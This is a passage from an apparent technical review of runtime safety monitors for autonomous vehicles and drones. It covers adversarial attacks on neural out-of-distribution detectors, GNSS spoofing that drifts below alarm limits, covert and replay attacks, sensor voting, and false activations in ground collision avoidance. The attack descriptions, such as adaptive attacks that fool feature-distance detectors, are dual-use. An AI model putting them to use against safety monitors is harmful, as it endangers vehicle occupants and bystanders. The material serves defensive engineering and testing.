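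The search always succeeds because x itself is within range and the detector labels it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, given a classifier robust at ε/2, we can build a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image if the classifier gives a different label to another image within ε/2 of it. This detector may reject some unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly.

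The search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network, so nobody can use this construction in a vehicle, but it is useful for checking whether a claim about a detector is plausible. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the best classifiers in 2021 classified about 79% of images correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255. A detector that was 90% robust to changes of 8 steps would imply a classifier that was 90% robust to changes of 4, which would have been a breakthrough. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Earlier re-tests, some by Tramèr and colleagues, had already broken many of these detectors completely.

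The proof shows that robust detection is as hard as robust classification if computing time doesn't matter, not that it is impossible. A method that used enormous computing power well could weaken this barrier, although Tramèr points to evidence that the limit is training data rather than computing power. The proof also covers only altered versions of familiar images. It does not address how hard it is to detect a photograph of an object the network has never learned, which the detector has to reject because no label is correct.

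### When a detector can learn to reject unfamiliar images

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether an algorithm trained only on familiar images can learn to reject unfamiliar ones. They call the task learnable if, with enough training data, the algorithm gets as close as desired to the best detector of its type in every case within a stated range.

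Let α be the share of unfamiliar images that the detector will meet. A necessary condition for learning is that, for every α,

least overall error = (1 − α) × least error on familiar images + α × least error on unfamiliar images

Suppose some images could belong to either group, and ignore the labels of the familiar ones. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar images, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar images, so the right-hand side is zero. No single detector can avoid both kinds of error, so the left-hand side is greater than zero. The best compromise depends on α, which cannot be determined from the training data, so detection is not learnable across all possible cases.

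Detection can be unlearnable even when the two groups do not overlap. For the fully connected neural networks that Fang and colleagues study, detection is learnable for all non-overlapping groups only if the number of possible images is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, a number with about 7,400 digits, so an algorithm that had to see most of the familiar ones would never finish training.

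The positive results are more useful to designers. If familiar images can come from only finitely many possible distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can come close to the least error on the familiar images and on every possible unfamiliar group at once. Fang and colleagues conclude that detectors can learn to reject images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several of the negative results positive by relaxing the definition of learning, roughly by letting the amount of data required vary from case to case.

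These theorems treat unfamiliar images as random draws from some distribution. An attacker would instead choose unfamiliar images as close as possible to the familiar ones, where the theorems offer the least assurance.

### Detectors before and after an attack

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared detectors using CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other kinds of object, as the unfamiliar ones. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%. The table gives the area under the curve:

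| Detector | No attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| ATOM | 91.4% | 3.3% | 49.8% | 0.1% |
| ATD | 80.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% | 35.0% |
| HALO | 83.4% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 48.9% |

Outlier exposure trains the network on unfamiliar images but not on altered ones. It is among the best detectors in the first column but useless in the others. ATOM also trains on altered unfamiliar images, which gives it some resistance to that attack but almost none to attacks that alter familiar images. HALO trains on altered images of both kinds. It scores about seven points lower than outlier exposure on unaltered images, and it does no better than guessing when the attacker alters both kinds.

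Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) report a much higher score in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. Their detector, AROS, treats the network's internal description of an image as the starting point of a motion, like the marble released in a bowl. Training encourages familiar images to settle at one resting point and unfamiliar ones at another, so the effect of a small alteration should fade. On the same two collections, AROS scored 88.2% without an attack, 80.1% under a standard attack and 76.4% under a stronger adaptive one. Another detector, DHM, fell from 100% to 1.8% under the standard attack.

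Mirzaei and Mathis measured a score of 37.1% for ATD under attack, close to the 35.0% in the table, which makes their testing method more credible. But the AROS figures come from its developers, and its lead is large enough to need independent confirmation. Lyapunov's theory guarantees a return to the resting point only from some region around it, and training does not prove that every altered image starts inside that region.

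Even if the figures are right, AROS is not accurate enough to control a vehicle's fallback by itself. When its threshold was set to classify 95% of one kind of image correctly, it misclassified 39% of the other kind without an attack and 45% with one.

A monitor that passes tests with random disturbances, such as rain or a dirty lens, may still fail under deliberate attack. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) found that a detector built on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, performed well under most kinds of noise and blur. Mirzaei and Mathis tested a different CLIP-based detector, which scored 88.3% on clean images, 60.4% with random noise and 0.8% under attack.

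### Attacks adapted to the monitor

An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports tests of a detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, much like the faster version of Vanderbilt's detector. With a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, the detector caught every altered image when the attack was designed without regard to it, but none when the attack also minimised the measured distance.

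The result was the same against a detector fitted to separate data, so the attacker needed to know only the type of detector, not its exact settings.

In the experiments above, the attacker changes the digital image directly, which on a vehicle would require access to the connection between the camera and the computer. An attacker outside the vehicle has to work through the lens, for example with the printed patches that Nesti and colleagues warn about. This is harder in one respect, because distance, angle and lighting change what the camera records. But a patch covering 1% of the image can change those pixels by up to 255 steps, so robustness to changes of 8 steps across the whole image provides no assurance against it. For lidar, the budget would have to describe how many measured points an attacker can add, move or remove. Digital tests are an easy way to reject weak monitors, but designers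 also need to test the real sensors with physical objects and signals.

### What defences can offer

**Certified detection** replaces a search for attacks with a proof that none can succeed within a stated budget. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) does this by calculating a range for every value inside the network. For example, if one unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ from pixel values of 0.5 and 0.2, its output is 0.4. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.03, the output can change by at most (2 + 3) × 0.03 = 0.15, so it lies between 0.25 and 0.55. Repeating this through every layer gives an upper limit on how familiar the altered image could appear. If that limit is below the acceptance threshold, no attack within the budget can get the image accepted.

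The ranges widen at each layer, as boxes do in reachability analysis, so the guarantee may be far weaker than the detector's real performance. Attacks can overestimate that performance because they may miss the worst case. The true worst-case score lies between the guaranteed score and the score under the strongest known attack.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concluded that certified detectors could not yet compete with detectors trained on attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) obtains certificates by adding random noise. These certificates cover attacks limited by the total change across the image instead of the change to each pixel. Designers should also check which error a certificate covers. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution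 Data (almost) for free* (2021) considers alterations only to unfamiliar images, so its guarantee does not prevent an attacker from altering familiar images to cause false alarms.

Randomisation can also help without a certificate. ROSS, the method in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026), adds random noise to 25 copies of each image and uses the median of their scores and how much the scores vary. It works with an already trained network. It adds about 2 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, during which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s covers 4 centimetres.

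At 8 steps out of 255, the best version of ROSS scored about 59% against either attack, averaged over six unfamiliar collections. HALO averaged 78% to 80% on the same six when the attacker altered one kind of image, so retraining the network still seems worthwhile. More noise made ROSS more robust up to a point but less accurate on ordinary images. In one set of tests, ROSS scored 91% without an attack and 19% with one when the noise was light, compared with 59% and 50% when it was heavy.

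These scores may be optimistic because the main attacks targeted the original detector, not the randomised one. Stoica and colleagues tried an adaptive attack in a smaller test and found it weaker than the ordinary attack, which they attribute to the noisy information it has to work with. But an attacker who knows about the defence can always use the ordinary attack instead, so the result suggests that the adaptive attack needed improvement. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), a fully adaptive attack usually lowered a different detector's score by 5 to 10 points more than the standard attack, to between 55% and 67% on three collections.

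**Checks against physics** use information that a single image lacks. As a vehicle approaches a parked lorry at 20 m/s, the measured distance should fall by 10 metres every half-second. If the camera network keeps reporting 70 metres, it fails the check. However, an attacker who adds 20 metres to every estimate passes, because the reported distance still falls at the right rate. The braking monitor would then switch at a reported 48.5 metres, when the lorry was 28.5 metres away. Even if the vehicle held its speed during the 0.3-second delay instead of accelerating, it would hit the lorry at about 13 m/s.

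A second kind of sensor, such as lidar, could expose the constant error. The attacker would then have to deceive both sensors consistently, which is harder if they work on different physical principles. But if any disagreement triggers the fallback, an attacker can force it by disturbing only one sensor. Adding sensors can therefore make missed manipulation rarer but unnecessary fallbacks more common.

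### A test protocol

Engineers can use the following steps to test a perception monitor before relying on it.

1. **State what the attacker knows.** Test against an attacker who knows nothing about the monitor, one who knows its type, and one who has a complete copy. The second is a realistic minimum for a military opponent, and the third protects the result against leaks and captured vehicles.

2. **Set a budget from what the enemy can physically do.** Specify changes to pixels, patches and lidar points separately, then increase each until the monitor fails. A small budget can be misleading. Mirzaei and Mathis note that the developers of ALOE, another detector, tested it with changes of 1 step out of 255. At 8 steps, its score in their own test was only 16%.

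3. **Attack the complete monitor in several ways.** Many attacks follow the network's gradients, which indicate how each pixel affects the output, and a defence can appear strong merely by hiding them. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an image-cleaning defence that did well against such attacks but collapsed under others that did not need its gradients. The tests should also include long, weak attacks. With δ = 6, Vanderbilt's running total never rises if every image has M = 5.

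4. **Report the worst result.** *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) averages its results over five attacks and a test with no attack. This is reasonable for comparing research methods, but an enemy will use whichever attack works best.

5. **Fix the threshold first, then report both error rates, with and without an attack.** Engineers should set the threshold using ordinary images that played no part in building the detector. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, one detector seemed robust only because its true false alarm rate was 77%. The usual research setting of 5% is also too high for a vehicle. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) considers even 1% unacceptable for driving, after trials on a laboratory race track. A stricter limit on false alarms forces engineers to loosen the threshold, which gives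 the attacker more room.

6. **Test the whole vehicle.** Record how long each detection takes and whether the fallback still keeps the vehicle in the safe set. If it does not, engineers must set the trigger threshold earlier or remove those conditions from the coverage.

If the vehicle stays safe in 300 independent runs under one attack, engineers can be 95% confident that this attack succeeds less than 1% of the time in the conditions they tested. The calculation does not apply to attacks they have not tried.

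## Detecting false sensor and navigation data sent by an enemy

An enemy can use a printed patch to change what a vehicle's camera records. It can also falsify the vehicle's position data, for example by broadcasting counterfeit satellite navigation signals (spoofing). Spoofing of aircraft is becoming more common, according to *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025). Runtime assurance assumes that measurements are accurate to within a stated error. The monitor has to detect when this assumption fails, using measurements that the enemy may also have falsified.

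### Residual tests

The standard check is to predict the next measurement, subtract the prediction from the one received, and raise an alarm if the difference, called the residual, is too large. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s should move 2 metres in a tenth of a second. If its satellite receiver reports a movement of 7 metres, the residual is 5 metres.

The alarm limit has to allow for ordinary noise. Suppose the vehicle takes ten readings a second and the residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, a limit of 1 metre gives a false alarm about every 26 minutes, and a limit of 0.5 metres gives one about every two seconds. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) adds that such limits need frequent recalibration as conditions change, which is impractical on a drone.

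These tests are good at catching crude attacks, such as a sudden false jump in position, which produces a large residual at once. But *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) points out that a slow drift can go undetected for a long time.

### Attacks that no monitor can detect

Some attacks would get past any test. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) proves that for systems described by linear equations, an attack is undetectable exactly when the system could have produced the same measurements in normal operation from some starting state.

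The attack in the previous section added 20 metres to every distance. If the error is there from the first reading, no calculation using only the readings can detect it, because a vehicle that really started 20 metres further back would produce the same readings.

An attacker who can also disturb the vehicle's motion can try to hide the disturbance by falsifying sensor data. In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor data during normal operation and plays it back while disturbing the vehicle. In a covert attack, the attacker removes the effect of the disturbance from the measurements in real time. For example, if the attacker reduced the braking deceleration by 1 m/s², the falsified speed readings would still show the full deceleration. Covert attacks are much harder to carry out than replay attacks because they require an accurate model of the vehicle and access to the right sensors.

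### How many false sensors a vehicle can tolerate

Extra sensors help if the attacker cannot falsify all of them. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves that a system can recover its true state only if the attacker falsifies fewer than half of its sensors.

Suppose five independent sensors each measure the distance to the lorry, and leave out noise. If three read 42 metres and two read 62, the vehicle can trust the three. If the attacker controls three, the false reading wins the vote. The table gives the limits when each sensor would be sufficient alone:

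| Sensors | False sensors the vehicle can outvote | False sensors that still leave a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |

With two sensors, the vehicle can detect that one is reporting false data but cannot tell which one, so detecting an attack is easier than recovering from it.

The sensors also have to measure the right things. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a vehicle can correct for q false sensors only if, for any two possible states, more than 2q sensors would give different readings over time. Suppose a drone has one satellite receiver and four speed sensors. If the drone were 20 metres away but moving identically, only the receiver's readings would differ, so one false signal is enough to deceive it about its position, even though it has five sensors.

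Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate the maximum number of false sensors. The proof concerns systems whose equations have arbitrary coefficients, so it gives less assurance about real vehicles, which often have many sensors for motion and very few for absolute position. Two satellite receivers on one drone aren't independent, because the same counterfeit signal can reach both. Similarly, the instruments and Auto GCAS on the F-16 that crashed in May 2023 relied on the same navigation unit.

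### Drifting below the alarm limit

Measurement noise gives an attacker room to hide. A typical navigation program predicts the vehicle's position from its speed, then moves the estimate part of the way towards the satellite reading. If e is the error in the estimate, r is the residual and K is the fraction of the residual that the program corrects, each reading changes the error to

e + Kr

Suppose the attacker knows the estimate and chooses every false reading to keep the residual r just below the alarm limit J. After n readings, the position error is nKJ. With K = 0.1, J = 1 metre and ten readings a second, it grows by 1 metre every second. The residual never exceeds the limit because each false reading shifts the next prediction in the same direction. The speed readings are genuine throughout, but they cannot correct an existing position error.

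*On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) assumes the worst case, an attacker with this much knowledge, to calculate an upper limit on the damage. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) treats whether the hidden error stays bounded as the critical question. In this example the error grows without limit, so no trigger threshold is large enough unless something else corrects the position.

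Suppose the vehicle passes a trusted roadside marker every 20 seconds and resets its position there. The error can then reach 20 metres, so the monitor must switch 68.5 metres from the lorry instead of 48.5. An advanced controller that starts braking at 60 metres and stops 5 metres short of the lorry would never reach the original threshold. With the new threshold, the fallback takes over before that controller begins to brake, and it does so on every journey, even when there is no enemy.

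A running total, like the one in Vanderbilt's image detector, reduces the margin. Engineers call this test CUSUM when it adds up residuals. If the monitor subtracts b for each reading and raises an alarm when the total passes τ, a hidden attacker can cause an error of at most

K(nb + τ)

With b = 0.3 metres and τ = 2 metres, this is 6.2 metres over the same 20 seconds, so the threshold is 54.7 metres. These settings also give fewer false alarms than the 1-metre limit. The fallback would still take over about 31 metres from the lorry, partway through a normal stop, unless engineers made the advanced controller stop further back. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) notes another advantage, that an attacker must know the current total to use the whole allowance.

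### A formation that drifts together

Drones in a group can measure the distances between them by radio and compare these with the distances calculated from their satellite navigation positions. This exposes an attack on one drone, but not an attack that shifts every drone's position by the same amount, because the two sets of distances still agree.

Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated this attack on the satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS) of eight drones running the ArduPilot autopilot. A false drift of 20 centimetres a second moved the whole group about 10.1 metres off course, and no built-in autopilot alarm went off in any of 20 runs. In a separate test, a published method for checking distances within a group flagged only one of 60 attacks.

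Park and Yoo ran a residual monitor on the recorded flight data. It detected the attack in every attack run and raised one false alarm in ten runs without an attack, but it did not provide the drones' true positions.

To recover the drones' positions, Park and Yoo gave half of them an "anchor", a source of absolute position that does not use satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. They worked out the shape of the group from the measured distances and fitted it to the anchors. This located the drones that had no anchor to within 0.39 metres. In another set of runs, the typical error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the anchors were false, but it rose to 2.27 metres when half were false, as the majority rule would suggest.

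Anchors can drift too, and this gives the attacker a new place to hide. Suppose an anchor may drift at up to γ during a flight of length T. The alarm has to tolerate a difference of γT. If the anchor happens to drift in the same direction as the attack, it hides another γT. An attack that starts at time s therefore has to exceed 2γT by the end of the flight, so the slowest rate of drift that the alarm can detect is

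v = 2γ/(1 − s/T)

If γ is 1 centimetre a second and the attack starts a quarter of the way through an 80-second flight, v is 2.7 centimetres a second. In the simulations, noise raised v to about 4 centimetres a second. An attacker who kept the drift just below that speed could move the group about 2.4 metres undetected in the remaining minute. This figure applies only to a constant drift. An attack that began slowly and then accelerated took 5.7 times as long to detect.

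Park and Yoo used no radio equipment or real drones, but they cite hardware tests by others in which a spoofer approximately preserved a formation over a wide area. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks for the same attack in the raw satellite signals instead of the calculated positions.

### Watermarks, authenticated signals and cross-checks

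**Watermarking** exposes replayed sensor data by adding a small random signal to the vehicle's commands. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) explains that an old recording lacks the response to this signal that real measurements show.

Suppose the vehicle checks its sensor data by adding a watermark to its motion, randomly braking or accelerating by an extra 0.1 m/s² for one second at a time. Each pulse changes its speed by 0.1 m/s. If it can measure each change only to within about 0.2 m/s, one pulse is too small to detect reliably. Averaging over 100 pulses reduces the error to about 0.02 m/s but takes 100 seconds, which is too long for a vehicle approaching a lorry. Stronger pulses would work faster but make the vehicle harder to control. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes this trade-off and mentions a scheme that reduces the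 effect on control by applying the watermark only periodically.

Watermarking relies on the attacker being unable to reproduce the vehicle's response to the watermark. A covert attacker can evade it anyway by removing only the attack's effects from the measurements, which leaves that response intact. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that injected test signals therefore don't improve detection of a worst-case attacker, even one who doesn't know the signal.

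Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system offers a service called OSNMA, which lets a receiver verify cryptographically that a navigation message came from Galileo. According to *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025), receivers that use it would easily detect the usual forgeries. But the check requires the receiver's clock to be roughly right, and researchers have deceived such a receiver by replaying genuine messages. Verifying a message also does not by itself verify when it arrived, and a receiver calculates its position from arrival times. A delay of a millionth of a second adds 300 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite. Galileo also has a separate Signal Authentication Service, which *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) simulates.

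An inertial cross-check compares the satellite position with one calculated from the vehicle's measured acceleration. Radio signals cannot falsify an accelerometer's readings, although *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) notes that attackers can disturb them with sound. A greater difficulty is that inertial errors grow over time, which already limited the inertial monitor in Collins Aerospace's taxiing system. Over a ten-minute flight, a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 1,800 metres. The monitor therefore has to tolerate a growing disagreement between the two positions, and an attacker who shifts the satellite position slowly enough can stay within that tolerance.

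A terrain cross-check compares the measured height above the ground with a stored map. An enemy cannot change the terrain to match a false position, and the check's error does not grow with time. But the check depends on a correct map, a working altimeter and distinctive ground. Over the sea or a flat plain, a position that is 500 metres wrong may give the same height as the true one.

No single check covers every case, so a designer has to ask which combination of checks the enemy could defeat at once. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) still describes stealthy spoofing as hard to detect, and learned detectors as promising but lacking training data that covers the range of possible attacks.

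### Staying safe without knowing which sensor is false

A vehicle whose sensors disagree can sometimes choose a command that is safe whichever sensor is right. If one sensor shows a lorry 42 metres ahead and the other shows it 62 metres ahead, the vehicle can brake for the nearer distance. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method. The filter leaves out each possible set of attacked sensors in turn and calculates which states fit the remaining measurements, allowing for noise. It then chooses the command closest to the advanced controller's request that is safe in all of those states.

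An experiment compared an ordinary safety filter with the new one on a real drone that had to stay inside a square 6 metres across. With the ordinary filter, the drone left the square under three of four attacks: freezing one position reading, scaling it to a quarter of its value, and shifting it by 1.5 metres. The fourth attack, added noise, did not push it out. With the new filter, the drone returned to the square and resumed its route. Under the shift attack it kept further from one side, presumably because a constantly shifted reading looks like a legitimate position, so the filter had to allow for the reading being either true or false.

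The experiment made detection easier in one respect. The attack took place in software, and the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first until the attacker changed it. Two real sets of sensors always disagree a little, which would make an attacker's small changes harder to detect.

The proof also assumes that a safe command always exists. If the drone could be at either the left or the right edge of the square, the filter may find no movement that is safe in both cases. Tan and colleagues then command the drone to stop. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) derives conditions under which a system can be kept safe whatever the attacked sensors report. These conditions matter most for aeroplanes, which cannot stop in flight.

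### Recovering after an alarm

Once a monitor detects an attack, the fallback has to control the vehicle without reliable measurements. A common response for drones is to land at once, but Dash and colleagues warn that the drone may land somewhere dangerous or where the attacker can capture it.

*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes a fallback that replaces false sensor readings with predictions from a physical model, called "virtual sensors". In the paper's example, false satellite data make a drone's altitude appear too high, so the drone descends. The system detects that the readings do not match the commands, switches to the fallback and returns the drone to a safe altitude. In the paper's comparison, the system worked faster and more accurately than two earlier methods, and slightly better still when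 it could identify the false sensor and keep using the others.

A virtual sensor is useful only for a short time because its errors grow as inertial ones do. An error of 0.1 m/s² in the model's acceleration puts the predicted position off by 180 metres after a minute. The prediction also needs an accurate starting point. If the attacker has already dragged the estimate 20 metres off course before the alarm, the fallback starts with that error unless the system has stored an estimate from before the attack and can determine when the attack began.

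Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that someone must also choose safe destinations before the mission. They propose using a language model to pick a landing place from the camera image, with a separate program to verify the choice, but have not yet evaluated the idea.

SpecGuard, built by Dash and colleagues, is designed to keep a vehicle within its mission's limits while it recovers from an attack. In their example, an earlier method prevented a crash after an attack on a drone's gyroscope but let the drone fly at 15 metres, below its 25-metre minimum. SpecGuard uses a neural network trained under simulated attacks. It recovered the vehicle in 92.1% of cases and prevented breaches of the mission's limits in 87.5%. Its success rates on real vehicles were about 90%.

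These are good results for vehicles that would otherwise crash. But they assume that the attacker falsifies only one sensor at a time, and the network has no safety proof. Using it as the fallback would put an unverified component where runtime assurance needs a verified one. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) considers attacks on several sensors and reports that its method substantially outperforms earlier ones during long attacks. So far, its tests have involved only a simulated pole balancing on a cart.

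## Limiting false activations so that operators keep the system on

A drone that lands whenever its sensors disagree is hard to deceive, but it will also land whenever a sensor has a harmless fault. Larger margins, stricter detectors and extra cross-checks make the fallback take over more often when nothing is wrong. An operator who finds these interruptions annoying or dangerous may switch the system off, which ends its guarantee even if no one has attacked the software.

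The same trade-off applies to the trigger threshold. In the F-16's 45-degree dive from the section on Auto GCAS, starting the recovery one second earlier leaves about 650 feet more to absorb errors in the map or the aircraft model. But fighter pilots often dive on purpose, and the earlier trigger will also interrupt dives they were about to end themselves.

### Why most activations are false

Suppose an aircraft needs rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours and its monitor triggers a false activation once in 1,000 hours. In 100,000 hours there will be one real activation and 100 false ones, so only about 1% of activations are real. The table shows how this share depends on the false activation rate.

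| False activation rate | False activations in 100,000 hours | Share of activations that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 100 | 1% |
| One per 10,000 hours | 10 | 9% |
| One per 100,000 hours | 1 | 50% |

The table already assumes that the monitor catches every real emergency, so only reducing false activations can raise the share.

At the rate in the first row, a pilot who flies 200 hours a year would experience a false activation about every five years and a real one every 500. Almost everything the pilot learns about the system from experience would therefore come from false activations. An enemy who can cause more of them would increase their share further without having to defeat the monitor.

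Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) report in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" earlier ground collision warnings or turned the systems off entirely. After a decade of U.S. Air Force work on the technology, the researchers considered excessive nuisance warnings its main limitation.

### The nuisance budget

The designers of Auto GCAS had to find out how late a recovery must start for pilots not to object to it. Earlier projects had used height above the ground, which works badly. Starting at 1,000 feet is too late in a 45-degree dive that needs about 1,900 feet for a 5-g pull-up, and far too early for a pilot deliberately flying level at 500 feet.

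Lyons and colleagues describe flight tests that measured time instead. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and started a recovery by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, so the engineers could tell whether a pilot had started earlier or later than intended. Whitcomb and colleagues discuss developing nuisance criteria with a pilot-activated recovery system, in which the pilot chooses when to start the manoeuvre and the computer flies it.

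These tests define the **nuisance budget**, the interval in which Auto GCAS has to act. It starts when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature and ends at the last moment when the aircraft's best possible recovery would still clear the ground. If the budget were 1.5 seconds, for example, the F-16 in the 45-degree dive would lose about 975 feet, and the allowances for delays, map errors and position errors would all have to fit within that distance. If they didn't fit, the designers would have to choose between annoying pilots and failing to prevent some crashes.

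According to Lyons and colleagues, pilots accept a recovery that is both timely and aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A gentle recovery has to start much earlier. A 2-g recovery from the same dive needs about 6,900 feet by the simplified pull-up formula, so it would have to begin more than seven seconds before the 5-g one. Pilots also leave a larger buffer in uncertain conditions, such as turbulence or poor visibility.

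### Pilots' trust in Auto GCAS

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what had influenced their trust in the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued the reliability they had seen in testing, the chevrons that let them anticipate a recovery, and the manoeuvre's resemblance to what they had trained to do themselves. These pilots had repeatedly watched the system work, so the qualitative interviews provide little evidence of how a newly qualified pilot would react.

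The Air Force therefore planned a four-year field study of operational pilots, which Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* describes. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) later analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots. Pilots who thought the system useful were much more likely to use it, while ease of use had a weaker, indirect connection. A survey cannot establish whether the use or the good opinion came first. But most pilots will never need rescuing, so their belief that the system is useful has to come from something other than their own rescue. Publishing videos of saves, as Lockheed Martin did, may therefore help persuade pilots to keep the system on.

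Trust also changes with experience. Wang (2025) used over 200 hours of flight test data from an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot to study how trust grows or declines, which a single survey cannot measure.

Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes Auto GCAS will always intervene might fly more aggressively, or use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can get. They do not report that this has happened. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. If the system prevented 98% of ground collisions, its design target, pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often to cancel the benefit completely, but even a much smaller increase would cause more deaths.

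### Bringing the system to light aircraft

The FAA has sponsored research on Auto GCAS for small private aeroplanes. In LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, the starting point is that private pilots often ignore or disable systems that give too many false warnings. The report distinguishes a nuisance activation, in which the system works as designed but acts unnecessarily or too early, from an erroneous activation, which results from a fault such as an error in the terrain map. It proposes the following limits, which are not FAA policy:

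| Event | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation while cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous ground | 1 per 1,000 flight hours |
| Nuisance activation while flying continuously at the minimum terrain clearance in mountains | 1 per 10 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision, en route | 1 per 100,000 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision, near an airport | 1 per 10,000 flight hours |

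Such numbers are useful because ASTM F3269 only recommends that designers state an acceptable false alarm rate. But even at the strictest nuisance limit, nearly all activations would be false. Private flying in the United States had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that automatic ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2% of these accidents. That is one preventable fatal accident in about 390,000 hours, during which the limit would allow 390 nuisance activations.

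Erroneous activations matter more because they can cause crashes. LeClair and colleagues use a **risk ratio**, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it, which has to be below 1. In ten million flight hours, the system might prevent about 25 fatal accidents. Over the same period, the en route limit would allow 100 erroneous activations that create a risk of collision. If more than about 25 of these ended in fatal crashes, the system would do more harm than good. The pilot can disconnect the system, but recognising an erroneous activation is much harder in cloud than in clear daylight.

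Hook and colleagues evaluated NASA software that monitors for collisions with the ground, tuned for the Cessna 172, a common light aeroplane. In simulations of more than 60,000 dangerous situations, it prevented 98.5% of collisions. To measure nuisance activations, they ran the monitor on 3,377 hours of real flights near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles, reconstructed from the positions aircraft broadcast by radio. The monitor would have activated 6,757 times, about twice an hour, and at least once on 34% of flights.

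Most of the repeated activations came from pilots practising landings. NASA's software already suppressed activations inside a rectangle around each known runway, and a comparison using one month's flights showed how much this helped:

| Runway suppression | Activations | Flights without an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 3,482 | 40% |
| On | 1,819 | 66% |

Many of the remaining activations occurred just outside the rectangles. Some were justified, because the pilots were practising emergency landings away from any runway. The reconstruction also used an estimated bank angle and left out wind, so two an hour is only a rough measure of the nuisance rate.

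LeClair and colleagues, who flew a version of the NASA software in a real aircraft for 61.3 hours, were more positive and described it as causing little nuisance. But even with no nuisance activations, 61.3 hours could establish only that the rate was below about one in 20 hours, at 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate below one in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation.

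### False positions and terrain warnings

In one of the flights that Hook and colleagues examined, the recorded altitude twice dropped erroneously to nearly zero within seconds, and the monitor activated both times. On other flights, errors in the satellite position made an aircraft on the runway appear to be beside it, which also caused false activations. An enemy could produce similar errors deliberately by broadcasting counterfeit navigation signals.

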